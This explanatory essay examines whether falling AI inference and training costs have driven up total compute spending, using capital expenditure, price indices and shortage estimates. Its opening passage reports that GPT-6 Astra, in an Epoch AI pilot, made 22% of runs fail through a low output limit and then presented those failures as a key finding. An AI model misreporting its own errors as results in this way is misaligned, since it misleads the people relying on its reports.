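In a test closer to a real job, Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Some of their errors were serious. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding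 about the models under test. Fable 5.1 did so well on a simpler task, making basic charts, that Epoch AI dropped the task from the test and partly automated it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the standard for employees. Work that falls short can still be useful, but someone has to find and fix the mistakes. Until that changes, an employer who buys AI for these tasks pays for compute on top of a salary, and most of the money that Barnett expects to move from wages to compute still goes to staff.

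## What happened to compute spending after early 2025

AI models still fall short of employees, but companies now spend far more on compute than when Barnett wrote. Some investors had expected efficiency to shrink the market, but it has not done so in nearly two years, even though methods kept improving.

### Efficiency gains after DeepSeek

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given score on standard tests fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a test by the price of those tokens. The number of tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer.

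Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and from competition between sellers. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which should sell at close to cost. They then divided out the fall in chip prices and attributed the rest, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. That matches the older estimate for training that Barnett used, though *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the new estimate a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

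The 13-fold annual fall that Roodman and Bye reported for Epoch AI in September 2026 is also a fall in price, so it too reflects more than algorithmic progress. It matches an estimate by Emberson and Roodman, who tracked how the cost of completing tasks has changed since 2023 across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices adjusted for capability fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The faster estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers list prices across the whole range of models. The average list price rose slightly. All of the adjusted fall came from new models that were better than their predecessors and cost about as much, so many developers were using their gains to improve their models rather than cut prices. Gundlach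 and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose three- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 point to faster progress, but they measure log-perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity had fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times the earlier rate of 0.022 a year. Their analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers 13 models going back to GPT-3.5.

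A model's predictions can improve because its developer found better methods or used more compute, so better predictions alone do not show greater efficiency. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research in a series of larger runs. If so, the jump reflects a delay rather than faster discovery. gw does not claim to know that this is true, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

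### The spending record

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had capital expenditure of over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier, which implies about $114 billion for the third quarter of 2025. It was also 84% of their total for 2024, which implies about $250 billion for that year, or $62 billion a quarter. The companies expect capital expenditure of $720–740 billion for 2026, nearly three times the 2024 total. Inflation can explain only a small part of this increase.

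In January 2026 the four companies planned to spend about $640 billion that year. They have since raised their plans, although Microsoft cut its own by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts (quoted in Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably together spend a trillion dollars that year.

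Capital expenditure is an imperfect measure of compute spending. Of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division, which also runs ordinary websites and databases. Capital expenditure can also leave out compute. Meta is funding only a fifth of two data-centre projects with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will lease the finished buildings.

Spending by the leading labs has grown faster. Anthropic's compute spending has reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion and is growing about fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Adding the labs' spending to the cloud companies' capital expenditure would count some compute twice, because labs rent data centres that cloud companies paid to build. The labs' growth rates also don't describe the whole market, since most AI compute probably goes to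 other users, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues.

The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown quickly, doubling about every nine months since 2024 (a factor of 2.5 a year) after growing even faster in 2023. Spending on chips may have grown more slowly, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar.

### The share of GDP

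Barnett's stronger prediction is that compute spending will grow as a share of GDP. A like-for-like test would use later figures for the measure in the original piece, US spending on computing hardware, which was about 0.6% of GDP in early 2025. Dividing the four companies' capital expenditure by US GDP would exaggerate the increase, because they also spend on buildings and on data centres outside the US.

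The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment, an indirect measure of compute spending, contributed about one percentage point to US real GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total (cited in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026). That was more than investment in information technology contributed at the height of the dot-com boom.

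A category that accounts for 40% of growth but less than 40% of GDP is growing faster than the economy, so its share of GDP is rising. For example, if GDP grows from $100 to $102.50 and AI-related investment grows from $3 to $4, that investment accounts for 40% of the growth, and its share of GDP rises from 3% to 3.9%.

This supports the direction of Barnett's prediction, but it cannot be used to update the 0.6% figure, because AI-related investment is a different category from computing hardware. The St. Louis estimate also measures real growth, which can exceed growth in dollars spent when equipment gets cheaper. It is therefore still unclear how much the hardware share has risen.

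### A shortage of compute

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the world's inference capacity with the demand for tokens. It considered a scenario in which every Nvidia chip of two recent types, which together made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, ran the open model Kimi K2.6. These chips could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second. The low figure applies to requests with very long inputs, such as large coding tasks, which take up much more of a chip's memory and time.

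For a fixed model and request length, this capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand appeared to be growing about tenfold. Epoch AI based the demand figure mainly on the number of tokens Google processed and on an estimate for all providers by the newsletter Exponential View.

The comparison probably overstates the shortage. If processed tokens grew tenfold while capacity grew 3.4-fold, and providers kept the same share of their chips busy, the average token must have needed only about a third as much compute as a year earlier. Smaller and more efficient models could explain that, and Epoch AI suggests they made much of the growth possible. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* later estimated that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

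There are other signs of a shortage, however. Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarded them for using its models at other times. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even with record capital expenditure.

When capacity is scarce, spending can rise through higher prices as well as greater volume. Suppose that at last year's price buyers would want ten times as many tokens, but providers can supply only 3.4 times as many. The price rises until buyers want only 3.4 times as many. If the price elasticity of demand is one, the price rises 2.9-fold and total spending tenfold. If the elasticity is two, buyers cut back more readily, so the price rises only 1.7-fold and spending 5.8-fold. In both cases spending grows faster than AI use, and the extra money goes to the owners of the scarce capacity.

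Prices have not risen that steeply. Zhu's index stopped falling between January and July 2026, as one would expect in a shortage, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a continued decline. OpenAI then cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% at the end of July. Epoch AI expects a split market, in which customers with valuable work pay more for the largest models and everyday users move to smaller ones.

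During a shortage, providers can use the compute that better algorithms save to serve waiting customers, and they have little reason to buy fewer chips until they have met that demand.

### What the correlation leaves open

Axios called the combination of falling unit costs and rising total spending a "classic Jevons Paradox", which assumes that the falling costs caused the extra spending. Barnett's main evidence in the Epoch AI piece has the same weakness. Barnett noted that compute spending had grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved, and argued that it would have fallen if progress reduced spending.

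The record refutes the claim that greater efficiency must always lower spending, but it cannot show what companies would have spent if algorithms had not improved. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the elasticity is 0.5, each year's progress makes spending 42% lower than it would otherwise have been. If other causes would have raised spending fourfold a year, it still grows 2.3-fold a year, and more than 4,000-fold over ten years. The totals would show the kind of increase that Barnett cites, even though better algorithms had held spending down the whole time.

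The sharp rise in compute spending since 2025 is evidence against the view of investors who expected total spending to fall. But the faster growth could come from a stronger effect of algorithmic progress or from stronger growth in the other factors that drive spending, so we can't infer from the rise alone how much algorithmic progress contributed.

### Other reasons to spend

Customers' demand for more capable models is an alternative explanation for the rise in compute spending. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Companies that earn this much more from AI have good reason to buy more chips.

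This cause is hard to separate from algorithmic progress, because better algorithms are one source of better models. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate progress at a fixed cost from progress that came with higher spending. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores improved about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant. Cost mattered much less on their mathematics and software tests, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved those skills without directly making the models more expensive to run.

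Rivalry between labs could raise spending even without new algorithms. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI used its larger computing capacity as a selling point. If investors compare labs by computing capacity, each lab has a reason to expand whenever another does. Better algorithms may strengthen this incentive, because competitors can copy a method more easily than they can acquire large numbers of chips.

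Investors' expectations also matter, because much of the money arrives before the revenue. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project. Lenders committed much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. They were betting on future demand, and larger training runs alone could have led them to make the same bet.

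Meta has given investors a reason for its spending that involves efficiency. Its AI system Muse takes a lot of compute to run, but the company expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and says this will make it profitable once revenue is large enough. By this account, Meta is willing to pay for compute now partly because it expects to need less per user later. This is more direct evidence for Barnett's mechanism than two rising trends, because it connects efficiency to a spending decision. However, it is only one company's explanation, given to shareholders who were worried about costs, and some of the saving may come from cheaper hardware.

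Those worries could limit spending no matter how fast algorithms improve. The four big companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that the capital expenditure of these four and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $500 billion of market value in a day after its October results, although investors were also concerned about slower growth in its search business.

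### Spending as a cause of progress

Higher compute spending may also increase measured algorithmic progress, because switching from LSTMs to transformers saves more compute in larger training runs.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows how large this effect could be, using estimates from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for 2017 to 2025:

| Training compute | Total efficiency gain | Average gain per year |
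|---|---|---|
| Grows as it actually did | 21,400-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Stays at 10<sup>18</sup> operations | 155-fold | 1.9-fold |

Even the 155-fold gain at a fixed scale came mostly from the one-time switch to the transformer.

The paper's current version estimates a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the paper's figure for the same period as 6,930. Small changes in how the researchers extrapolate from their experiments can alter the total considerably. But in the current version, the gain is still much smaller for small runs than for large ones, at only about 20-fold for 10<sup>16</sup> operations.

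Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. If a series of ever larger models all used the same design, a transformer divided into experts, their efficiency advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at twofold, which would show no progress. If Barnett's trend uses an old baseline, some of the measured progress that accompanied higher spending may be a result of the spending itself.

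Developers may also need compute to discover better methods. Researchers at the University of Chicago, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A method may look unremarkable in a small experiment and show its benefit only in a large one, so labs with bigger budgets can find improvements that others miss.

This effect is compatible with the one Barnett proposes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only if its developer has enough compute to use them. A lab at this limit gains nothing from a new method until it buys more chips. Progress would then encourage spending, which would make further progress possible.

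Most of this evidence concerns pretraining. Forethought thinks it likely that newer techniques, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, also work better at large scale, but it found no conclusive data. Cheaper inference may also depend on earlier spending, because a small model distilled from a large one gets part of its efficiency from the compute used to train the large one. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as algorithmic progress.
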